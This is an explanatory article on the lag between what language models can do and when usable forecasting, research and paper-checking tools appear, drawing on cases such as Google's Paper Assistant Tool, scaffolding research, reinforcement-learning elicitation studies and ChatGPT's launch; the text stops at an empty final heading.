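# The lag between what AI models can do and the forecasting, research and decision tools people can use

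## What is the lag between a model's abilities and a usable tool?

AI models can often do a useful job before anyone has a tool that does it. The application lag is the time from when a model could support a use to when a usable tool for it exists, or to when people use such a tool routinely. Much of the interest in this lag concerns epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true or decide well. Examples include forecasting systems, research assistants, aids to group deliberation, and software that looks for mistakes in scientific papers.

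Mistake-finding is a good first case because several of its dates are on record. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers, put one deliberate error in each, and gave them to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. They worded the request in three ways, collected three answers to each wording, and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers identified it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. It also reported some errors that didn't exist, and the six papers where it missed the error all lacked a complete proof that it could have checked. Eight other models of the time found none of the errors.

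In the spring of 2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 could have got a rough check of a short argument, but tools built for that purpose took longer to appear. After a simple calculation error in a widely reported paper on black plastic kitchen utensils, volunteers started The Black Spatula Project to see how many such errors language models could catch. When heise online published *No more calculation errors?*, the project had covered about 500 papers and a second one, YesNoError, had covered more than 37,000, though most of the papers YesNoError had flagged still needed a human check. In November 2025 Google offered a checker, later named the Paper Assistant Tool, to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reported that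 authors had opted in with more than 80% of the submitted papers, and that 97% of survey respondents would use the tool again. Three machine learning conferences then offered it too, the last of them for one week in September 2026, according to *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026). Google released a public version, Deep Review, on 14 October 2026 after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts, according to *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026).

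### From base model to epistemic tool

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the product of that stage alone is a base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. Someone who types in a question may get back a list of similar questions, since that is one way such a text might continue. Instruction training makes the model answer instead: developers train it further on requests paired with good replies, and on people's judgements of which replies are better. For recent models they add training in working through a problem at length before answering. The underlying model of a tool is the general model on which the tool runs, and it has nearly always had this later training. (Usage differs among writers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) applies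 "base models" to the models underneath AI agents generally.)

A trained model does not show everything it can do at the first request. Elicitation means getting it to show an ability it already has, by improving the prompt, giving it tools, sampling many answers, or training it a little more. In Liu and Shah's pilot, asking the model specifically about errors produced far more useful answers than asking it to write a review. An ability is a latent capability if known methods could bring it out with little extra data or computing power, but no one yet uses the model that way. The definition includes this limit because, with enough new training data and computing power, a developer can create an ability the model never had.

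A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it steps, tools, searches, repeated runs and checks. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for building one. A single call to a model with a whole paper as input runs short of room, since checking a hard proof can take more reasoning than the model can hold at once. Calling the model many times finds more errors but buries them in a long list of possible problems. If each call lists 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of catching the critical one, ten calls leave the author with about 100 items to search for the critical one. This multiplies the verification cost, which is the time and money a user spends checking output before relying on it, by ten.

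Their scaffold works in four steps:

1. One model call divides the paper into overlapping segments by theme, such as theory or experiments.
2. It assigns each segment a budget of computing power according to how dense and difficult the material is.
3. Separate review agents examine the segments, each with the full paper at hand for context.
4. A last agent merges the reports, removes duplicates, and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist.

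None of this changes the underlying model. An author at one of the conferences saw only the finished tool, which took a manuscript and returned comments on it.

### Four dates and three stretches

Any application of this kind has four dates:

1. A model could do the task if someone elicited the ability well.
2. A prototype shows a model doing it.
3. A usable product is on offer.
4. The intended users rely on it.

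The fourth date is uptake, when the people or institutions the tool was meant for begin to use it routinely. Trials and a burst of curiosity after a launch do not count. Three stretches of time separate the four dates: the elicitation stretch, from ability to prototype; the product stretch, from prototype to product; and the uptake stretch, from product to routine use.

Suppose that a model released in January 2024 can compare a witness's evidence to a parliamentary committee with everything the same witness has said before, and can flag the contradictions. Nobody tries this until September 2024, when a graduate student posts a working demonstration. In June 2025 a company starts selling a version with links to the official record. Committee clerks distrust it at first, then test it, then wait for a procurement round, and by September 2026 they use it for every hearing. The elicitation stretch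 was 8 months, the product stretch 9 and the uptake stretch 15. The company could put the lag at 9 months (demonstration to product), a historian of technology at 17 (ability to product) and a committee chair at 32 (ability to routine use). All three would be right, so a claim about the lag needs to specify its two end points. Dividing the lag also matters because the stretches need different remedies. A better prompt in early 2024, for example, would not have sped up the procurement round.

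Real cases are less tidy. In paper-checking, the length of the product stretch depends almost entirely on whether the task is taken to be checking short test papers or full-length ones. For short papers written as a test, the elicitation stretch was about three months, from GPT-4's release to Liu and Shah's study in June 2023. The product stretch, from that study to the public release of Deep Review, was 40 months. But real manuscripts are longer, and seven successes on short papers are weak evidence that GPT-4 could have checked one. The well-documented prototypes for full-length papers date from late 2025, and include Google's first pilot, in November, and a checker described in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). *To Err Is Human* used OpenAI's GPT-5 twice, first to find mistakes and then to discard false alarms. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that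 the checker flagged in a sample of published papers, and it caught 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers had planted in copies of their own work. The product stretch for full-length papers, counted from Google's pilot, was 11 months.

When a tool becomes available also depends on the user. Authors could open Deep Review in October 2026, but a tool for journal reviewers was still in development later that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026).

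People can also start using a model for a task before a dedicated tool for it is released. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. He and his co-workers had used a recent OpenAI model to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers posted online. The model flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors had already run such a check and fixed what it found. The later figure amounts to two papers, where the earlier rate would have given about eight, and he allows that errors may be harder for a model to find in arguments that AI helped to write. If his explanation is right, many mathematicians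 were already checking their drafts with a general chatbot before Deep Review opened to the public.

### Lag, overhang and scaffold lead

The application lag is easy to confuse with a capability overhang, which is the gap at one moment between what existing models can do and what people get from them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang in nearly those terms, emphasizing the value that people, businesses and countries capture at scale. It adds that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) compares the overhang with the fifteen years it says computers took to show up in productivity statistics. But that figure is a lag, and it doesn't measure how much ability went unused in any one of those years.

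The overhang depends on both the lag and the pace of improvement. Let A(t) stand for what models can do at time t, and suppose that people's tools deliver what models could do L months earlier. The overhang is then A(t) − A(t − L). If models improve steadily by r points a month, the overhang is r × L. With a lag of 12 months and an improvement of 1 point a month, it is 12 points. If the lag shrinks to 8 months and the pace doubles, the overhang is 16 points once the new pace has held for 8 months. Tools can therefore arrive faster than before while the unused ability still grows, and a large overhang doesn't prove that the lag is long. This calculation only illustrates how the lag and the overhang move, because there is no single scale of ability on which to do it for real tools.

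The scaffold lead is how many months of progress in underlying models a good scaffold is worth. It measures a tool's advantage, not a delay. Jayaram and colleagues tested their scaffold on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors that later led to corrections or retractions. These known errors were the ground truth, meaning the later or independent facts used to score answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single call and 89.7% inside the scaffold.

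To convert that gain of about 34 percentage points into a scaffold lead, which is measured in months, someone would have to find the first later model that reaches 89.7% in a single call and count the months between the two models. Extrapolating from the 21.1% that the best system scored when the test first appeared would not work as a shortcut, because the graders in that earlier round required a stricter match with the known error.

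A team that had its scaffold ready on the day the model came out would have the full scaffold lead and no lag. A tool that is little more than a text box and a good prompt has almost no scaffold lead, but it can still arrive years late. Google DeepMind notes that early scaffolds often transferred poorly to later generations of the models they depended on, so a lead may not last, and a team might have to rebuild it with each release.

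### Where the question comes from, and four possible causes

Writers on AI and epistemics ask about this lag because they want to know whether people could have useful applications sooner than the market would supply them. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that they could. The answer depends on the window for acceleration, the period in which deliberate effort could deliver a tool sooner than it would otherwise arrive. In the invented example, a funded team that began in January 2024 and needed six months could have had a product in July 2024, eleven months ahead of the company. If the team had begun in January 2025, it would have finished a month after the company.

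The width of such a window, and the kind of work that would make use of it, depend on what holds the tool back. There are four main candidates, and Forethought proposes work on all of them. Data may be missing, either examples a model could learn the task from or the ground truth needed to measure its performance. Scaffolds may be missing because nobody has yet worked out which steps, searches and checks the task needs. Interfaces may be poor, so that a system that works well for its makers never reaches other people in a form that fits their work. Or demand may be weak because the intended users do not want the answers, do not trust them, or would spend more time checking them than the tool would save.

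## How can we tell that an ability was there before the tool?

A tool that works today may rely on an ability that models have had for years, or on one that came with the latest release. There was a lag only in the first case. Google's manuscript checker, Deep Review, could be an example of either. If GPT-4 could have found the same errors in 2023 using the same scaffold, the tool came more than three years late. If the job needed a model from late 2025, Google built the tool quickly. Release dates can't tell us which is true, because they show when people built a tool and not when they first could have built it.

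### Running an old model with today's methods

The clearest test is to give the old model the prompts, searches and checks that people use now, without changing its weights (the numbers set in training). If it does the task, the ability is at least as old as the model.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes LATS, a scaffold that lets a model write code, run it, review what went wrong and search through alternatives. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat its successor GPT-4, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 therefore had the ability to reach that level before anyone wrote the scaffold, though doing so took roughly 80 times the usual computation per problem.

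An old model that passes a test using today's methods may not have had the whole ability itself, because the methods may supply part of it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the weaker models made large and reliable gains over 72 runs. The researchers attribute this to the strong model working out the structure of the task once and writing it into the scaffold, so that the weak model only has to do what remains. If a 2023 model succeeds with such a scaffold, its weights were good enough, but nobody in 2023 had a 2026 model to write the scaffold. A test meant to date a lag should therefore allow only methods that a competent team could have devised at the time.

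Some of the ability may also always depend on the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to match scaffolded systems without using the scaffold. Models of the same size as those in the scaffolded systems still performed worse than those systems, but larger models, longer written reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also shows that, under an assumption from complexity theory, a scaffold running a search can do things that a model limited to a short stretch of reasoning cannot. In such cases, there was still a lag if the scaffold could have been written earlier, but no prompt would have ended it.

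The test becomes harder to interpret once it includes training. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned both ordinary pretrained models and models with random weights on modern reasoning data. The models with random weights had learned nothing beforehand, yet they scored well above trivial levels on competition mathematics and programming. An old model that passes after heavy training on recent data may therefore have learned the task from that data.

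Success after light training is better evidence that a model already had an ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced reasoning on a par with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and takes this to mean that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports that reading with earlier controlled experiments: methods that change few parameters fail to teach a model a substantially different skill, and full fine-tuning succeeds only if it lasts about as long as pretraining. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that trains a model for 100 steps while updating only a random fraction of its parameters, then divides its score by the score after updating all of them. Running the same test on similar models that lack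 the behaviour gives a baseline. If the tested model can learn the behaviour with a much smaller fraction of its parameters updated than the others need, it probably had most of the behaviour already.

Failure tells us less than success. The old model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Few people rerun old models, so most evidence about how much better methods add is indirect. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for it, the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the new method. The estimate takes four steps:

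1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computing power C, without the method.
2. Measure its performance with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the computing power that would train an unaided model to that second level.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is a verifier, a second model that rates 100 candidate solutions to a school mathematics problem and submits the one it rates highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. They estimate that the larger model took 26 times more computing power to train, so adding the verifier helped more than increasing training computing power 26-fold. Many of their figures are lower bounds like this one, because they ran no experiments and relied on comparisons other researchers had made.

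| Kind of method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (worked examples, step-by-step reasoning) | about 2 to more than 67 | none | up to 50 times |
| Tools (calculator, web browser, text retrieval) | none to more than 43 | 0.01% to 3.3% | nearly unchanged |
| Scaffolds | more than 10 for LATS; too little data for others | none | about 80 times for LATS |
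| Choosing among many answers | about 6 to more than 100 | up to 0.45% | up to 1,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on better data | none to more than 130; more than 3,900 for following instructions | 0.04% to 10% | unchanged |

The ranges are wide because the gain depends heavily on the task. For example, the model with a calculator, a search engine and a translation system improved a lot at arithmetic but hardly at all at translation.

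Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their measure. A huge gain may only mean that extra training barely helps on that test; one method of extrapolation gave a figure of 1.2 million for a mathematics model, which they considered implausible. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. The early figures for step-by-step reasoning came from a large model that was trained on too little data for its size, and newer models gave much smaller gains. The measure often fails altogether for scaffolds, in the cases that matter most for research tools. A bare model can't browse the web or run an experiment however long it is trained, so C′ doesn't exist.

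The figures in the table describe models from the GPT-3 era. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still relied on estimates of this kind and noted that nearly all the methods behind them dated from 2022 and 2023. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, extended the measure to the first reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores, used it to estimate the compute needed to match OpenAI's o1, and divided that by the compute for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9-fold on graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and model pairs, it ranged from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold, with a central estimate near 10-fold. For Anthropic's models, training and longer thinking at the time of use each accounted for about half of the gain. About a tenth of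 the tests showed essentially no gain.

Nobody has a good figure for how fast such gains accumulate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) put progress in methods, including those applied after pretraining, at about 3.5 times a year, but took a key parameter from only two model families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and finds too little public data to estimate a trend for post-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain from a single innovation also changes with scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

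Comparing a gain G with a lag requires converting the gain into months. If effective training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the gain is equivalent to 12 × ln G / ln g months of growth. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so a gain of 10 equals about 20 months if nothing else improves. If better methods also make that compute 10 times as effective each year, g is 41 and the same gain equals about 7 months. An estimate of a scaffold lead made this way could easily be off by a factor of three.

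### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Developers make reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to right answers. If this only draws out what the base model could already do, many of the abilities that appeared with reasoning models are older than they look. If it adds abilities, the lag before people can use them in tools starts with this training, not with the base model.

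Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of being right on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem the model gets right 2% of the time, the chance in 256 tries is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, so by this measure the model can solve the problem. But a user who asks once gets a wrong answer 98 times in 100, and a user who asks 256 times gets about 5 right answers and 251 wrong ones. That user needs a way to pick out the right answers before the model is usable as a tool.

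Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 tries at each. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 held-out problems. Training raised its score on a single try from 10.2% to 28.3%, but with 256 tries the base model solved 69.1% of the problems and the trained model 63.9%. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, the same base model solved 23 given enough tries. A version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

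The researchers read the base model's answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases included at least one valid line of reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern. They concluded that this training makes right answers more frequent but adds no new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the score at every number of tries.

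Their evidence that training adds little ability is stronger than their evidence that it removes any. After a shorter period of training, three of the six algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model at 256 tries on the held-out problems, and all six did on an easier set. The clear losses came with longer training. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the main comparison on two smaller models and also found that training improved accuracy but not coverage.

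Several groups replied that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen abilities a model already has. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Physics of Language Models* accepts this as an exception to what reinforcement learning mostly does. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a starker example, in which a model reads images and finds routes through mazes. On mazes with five or more steps and at least two turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 tries. After training, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. Failing all 512 tries at one maze is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6%, but an ability that rare would be of little use.

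Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, questioned the measure itself. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance of success on each try is around 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 tries (pass@256) is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the score and may narrow the range of answers. This happened during most of their own training run. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, accuracy on one try rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total score didn't show the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the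 base model's on difficult tests.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training strengthens simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it never produced before. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in 0.24% of tries. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves it 59% of the time. One could say the base model already had the ability, since it would probably succeed within a few hundred tries. With ten steps it would need about 170,000 tries on average, so saying it already had the ability would no longer mean much.

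A more recent experiment shows how small the change can be. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a base model of 4 billion parameters that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on one try and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They let the base model write, but used the trained model's first choice for the next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. Substitutions at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. But making it write "Wait" at fixed points, as the trained model often does, cut accuracy by more than half. Most of the gain came from making the right choice at the right moment, and the researchers found no simple rule that could replace the trained model.

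The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for ordinary training runs on small models, with exceptions where training is long or aimed at problems the model still fails. The base model matters in either case. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied the same first stage of reinforcement learning, which used no human-written solutions, to two base models. The 104-billion-parameter model reached 65.3% on AIME 2026, and the trillion-parameter model reached 84.2%.

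### Latent at what price?

An ability can be more or less latent, depending on how much effort it takes to make right answers frequent enough (elicitation) and to recognise them (selection). Suppose each answer has a probability p of being right and takes g units of effort to generate and v to check, and the checker always recognises a right one. A right answer then takes (g + v)/p units of effort on average, plus a share of any one-time effort spent on training or building.

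If 2% of a model's answers are right and each answer takes ten minutes to check, a user spends more than eight hours checking for every right answer found. Training that raises the share to 20% cuts this to 50 minutes. A filter can save as much time without changing the model. If it kept every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it would reduce 256 answers to about 18, of which 5 are right, and the user would spend about half an hour per right answer. Even the 2% model is useful where a program can check answers with almost no effort, as with code that must pass a test, but no such program exists for many questions in research and policy.

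One-time costs vary just as much. An opening word is free, and a small team can afford to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, but a fifth of a frontier training run is still far more than most toolmakers can afford, so an ability that is latent for OpenAI may be out of reach for them. Distillation from a later model falls outside the definition, because the teacher model didn't exist at the time.

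When we date an ability, we should also state how much work people had to do to use it. Liu and Shah's test of GPT-4, for example, had no step for choosing among the nine answers per paper, so the errors it found were useful only to someone willing to read all nine and discard the false alarms. The test is enough to show that a rough aid for patient authors was possible in 2023, but not a checker that a busy journal editor could have relied on.

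## Did ChatGPT reveal abilities that were already there?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the best-known case of a product that seemed to give the public an ability models already had. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, then the leader of OpenAI's alignment team, said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors and that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. If the chat window made the difference, poor interfaces may be holding back other tools too. But OpenAI also changed the training, the price and the sign-up rules between 2020 and 2022, and any of these could explain part of ChatGPT's success.

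### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), published in May 2020, described GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it. Users could set it a task by describing what they wanted or giving a few examples in the prompt. That June, OpenAI (2020) began offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. The API kept no record of a conversation, so software that held one had to resend the earlier exchanges with every request.

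Few people could use it at first. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that access was free for two months, but only for customers who qualified. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). The company also reviewed each product built on the API before launch and asked, among other things, how open-ended it was, because a service that generates any text on request is easy to misuse. An outside company would probably have struggled to get a general-purpose chatbot through that review.

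OpenAI dropped the waiting list in the countries it served on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). By then it had added the Instruct models, which followed requests better than GPT-3 did. It had also improved the Playground, a web page where people could type a prompt and read the reply without writing code. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, the best-documented of the Instruct models. It also finished training the GPT-3.5 series, an update of GPT-3, early that year.

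OpenAI kept changing how it trained its API models until the week of ChatGPT's launch. According to a launch-day VentureBeat report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the older text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate replies that people had written and the model's own most highly rated replies, while the new text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Leike's "almost a year" therefore fairly describes the underlying model, but developers had only just received a GPT-3.5 model with this further training.

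ChatGPT was trained with the same method, plus conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides, according to OpenAI (2022). It was free during what OpenAI called a research preview. Users could ask a follow-up question or correct a misunderstanding in the same chat. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, told Heaven that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ substantially in raw ability on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted. His colleague Liam Fedus said the added conversations had improved ChatGPT a great deal.

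The length of the lag depends on which earlier model counts as the first with ChatGPT's abilities. ChatGPT came almost 30 months after GPT-3's API, ten months after InstructGPT, and less than a week after text-davinci-003.

### A reception that OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI's staff had not foreseen the demand for ChatGPT. Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand what was driving it. Fedus had thought ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed before, although a private trial had given the team some confidence.

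Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a fuller explanation in 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, so OpenAI already had a stronger model while the public was discovering what GPT-3.5 could do. After using GPT-4, the staff saw mostly flaws in GPT-3.5. OpenAI had to pay the roughly 200 people who tested ChatGPT before its release. Brockman expected GPT-4 to be the model people wanted, and saw the ChatGPT launch mainly as a way to test the company's servers before GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

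The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December (ITIF, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*, 2023) and 100 million monthly users in January, when about 13 million people visited on an average day (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). These figures are based on web traffic estimates from the firm Similarweb, not OpenAI's own counts. AI Impacts found them plausible in *How popular is ChatGPT?* but rejected the claim of an outright record, since the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster. However, Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, while AI Impacts found no news articles about ChatGPT before its launch.

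Many of the first users may only have been curious, so the January figure doesn't establish uptake. Uptake was clear by July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

### Did the interface do it?

The argument that the interface made the difference rests on the contrast between these numbers and the use of earlier models. In March 2021, the API had tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI later ended the waiting list and released the Instruct models, but for a year the API saw no growth like ChatGPT's.

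But counting developers understates how much people used GPT-3. The model was already producing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, enough for about 350 words for each of ChatGPT's 13 million daily visitors in January 2023. Much of this text reached people through other companies' products, such as tools for search or for summarizing customer complaints. In late 2022, a very large number of people began to use a model directly and for their own purposes.

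People could also talk with models before ChatGPT. One of the 300 applications let them talk with Lucy, a character in a virtual-reality story. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) classed 8.4% of the prompts that customers had sent through the API as chat. These examples show that a conversational format was not enough to make GPT-3 a mass product. But neither was a free general assistant, so they don't show how popular one would have been in 2021.

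Some of the growth that people credit to the chat window may have come from ChatGPT being free. The API charged for use after its first months, and making a product free can attract millions of people even if its design stays the same.

Training is the other rival explanation, and there is direct evidence on how much it contributed. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 instruction training, using replies and rankings from about 40 contractors. Contractors then compared the outputs of different models on prompts from customers whose data had played no part in the training:

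- They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points.
- They preferred it 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples.
- They preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Contractors who had supplied no training data for InstructGPT had similar preferences to those who had. In tasks where the answer should come only from the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

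The first two results give a rough estimate of how much prompting and training each contributed. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 by odds of 5.67 to 1 (85 to 15) and well-prompted GPT-3 by 2.45 to 1 (71 to 29). If preferences work like chess ratings, dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds that well-prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3, about 2.3 to 1. By this estimate, the prompt contributed nearly as much as the further training, though the margins of error are wide enough that either could have contributed more. The prompt was the best of four written by two of the researchers after each had spent an hour with the model.

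A developer in 2020 could have put a prompt like that behind a chat window, hidden from users, so about half of the improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT was available to anyone with API access and some skill. The rest required work by OpenAI's contractors and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. That extra effort was small enough to call the ability latent from OpenAI's point of view, but a user who typed a plain question into the Playground in 2020 did not have access to it.

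Most of this gain had reached API customers by early 2022, so it can't explain why use rose sharply only in November. Free access, the chat window and the dialogue training all arrived on the same day. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to give some new users the older model in a free chat window and others the new model in the old Playground. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports only the claim that the interface helped once training had made the model easy to talk to. Nobody can say how much of the growth the interface would have produced at the API's price.

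### Galactica had an open interface too

Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, with a free public demo. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe training the model on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, code and scientific databases. They believed that language models would be people's next interface for scientific knowledge, and the test results gave them some reason for optimism. Galactica recalled 68.2% of a set of technical equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, and set a new record on a test of questions about medical research.

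Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November, after three days. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts that Meta had advertised that the model could summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles, and that users quickly found it produced false statements in convincing scientific prose. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said a year later that Galactica had always been a research project, and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver was too big.

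ChatGPT also made things up. OpenAI listed plausible but wrong answers first among the chatbot's limitations, and *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* reproduces a December 2022 tweet in which Brockman warned that people could not yet rely on it for anything important. Pineau said that Galactica made up less than other models did. If she is right, greater accuracy doesn't explain why ChatGPT stayed online.

A better explanation is that people wanted different things from the two systems. Someone who asks for a birthday poem or a politer email can judge the reply just by reading it. Someone who asks for a review of the research on a drug has to look up the claims and references, as users of AI research tools still do. Galactica's makers had offered it for the second kind of work without a scaffold that found real sources and tied each statement to one of them, which would have made checking easier. They relied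 on what the model had stored in its weights and left document search for later, though they acknowledged that even larger models would probably need it.

Galactica's three-day demo was too short to measure demand, and Meta ended it under heavy criticism, not because people had stopped using it. Pineau was still getting requests for the model a year later. Galactica is good evidence that an open interface does not make a language model a dependable epistemic tool, but weak evidence of how many scientists would have used it anyway.

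### Lessons for specialised tools

A better interface is most likely to shorten the lag when users can tell a good answer from a bad one at a glance. They can rarely do this with forecasts and research summaries. A chat window can make these easier to request, but users still need a track record or a source to know whether to believe them.

The makers of forecasting, research and decision tools can learn from InstructGPT to collect the requests people really make. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, but contractors preferred InstructGPT to those versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The researchers believed one reason was that such collections favour tasks with easily scored answers. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming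 made up about 57%. OpenAI knew this because people had been typing prompts into the Playground. That early and rather clumsy interface supplied data for the training that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, which is a reason to release a specialised tool to a few real users before it is good.

OpenAI's misjudgement of demand is harder to generalise from, because the company could release a free chatbot to the public and let millions of people find uses for it. A tool for parliamentary clerks or drug regulators has perhaps a few hundred possible users, who cannot adopt it without going through set procedures.

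ChatGPT is also a poor guide to how long lags usually last. People discuss it because it succeeded, and if only one in a hundred new interfaces to an existing model takes off, studying only that one will make interfaces look decisive. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, which was exceptional even among popular consumer apps. One company owned the model, set the rules for access and built the product, so part of the delay came from its own caution about open-ended uses. A toolmaker working with a freely available model would not face that delay. ChatGPT also changed the conditions for every later tool, because developers and customers now know that a language model can hold a useful conversation, which most of them had never seen in 2021.

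## How much of the progress in AI forecasting came from scaffolding?

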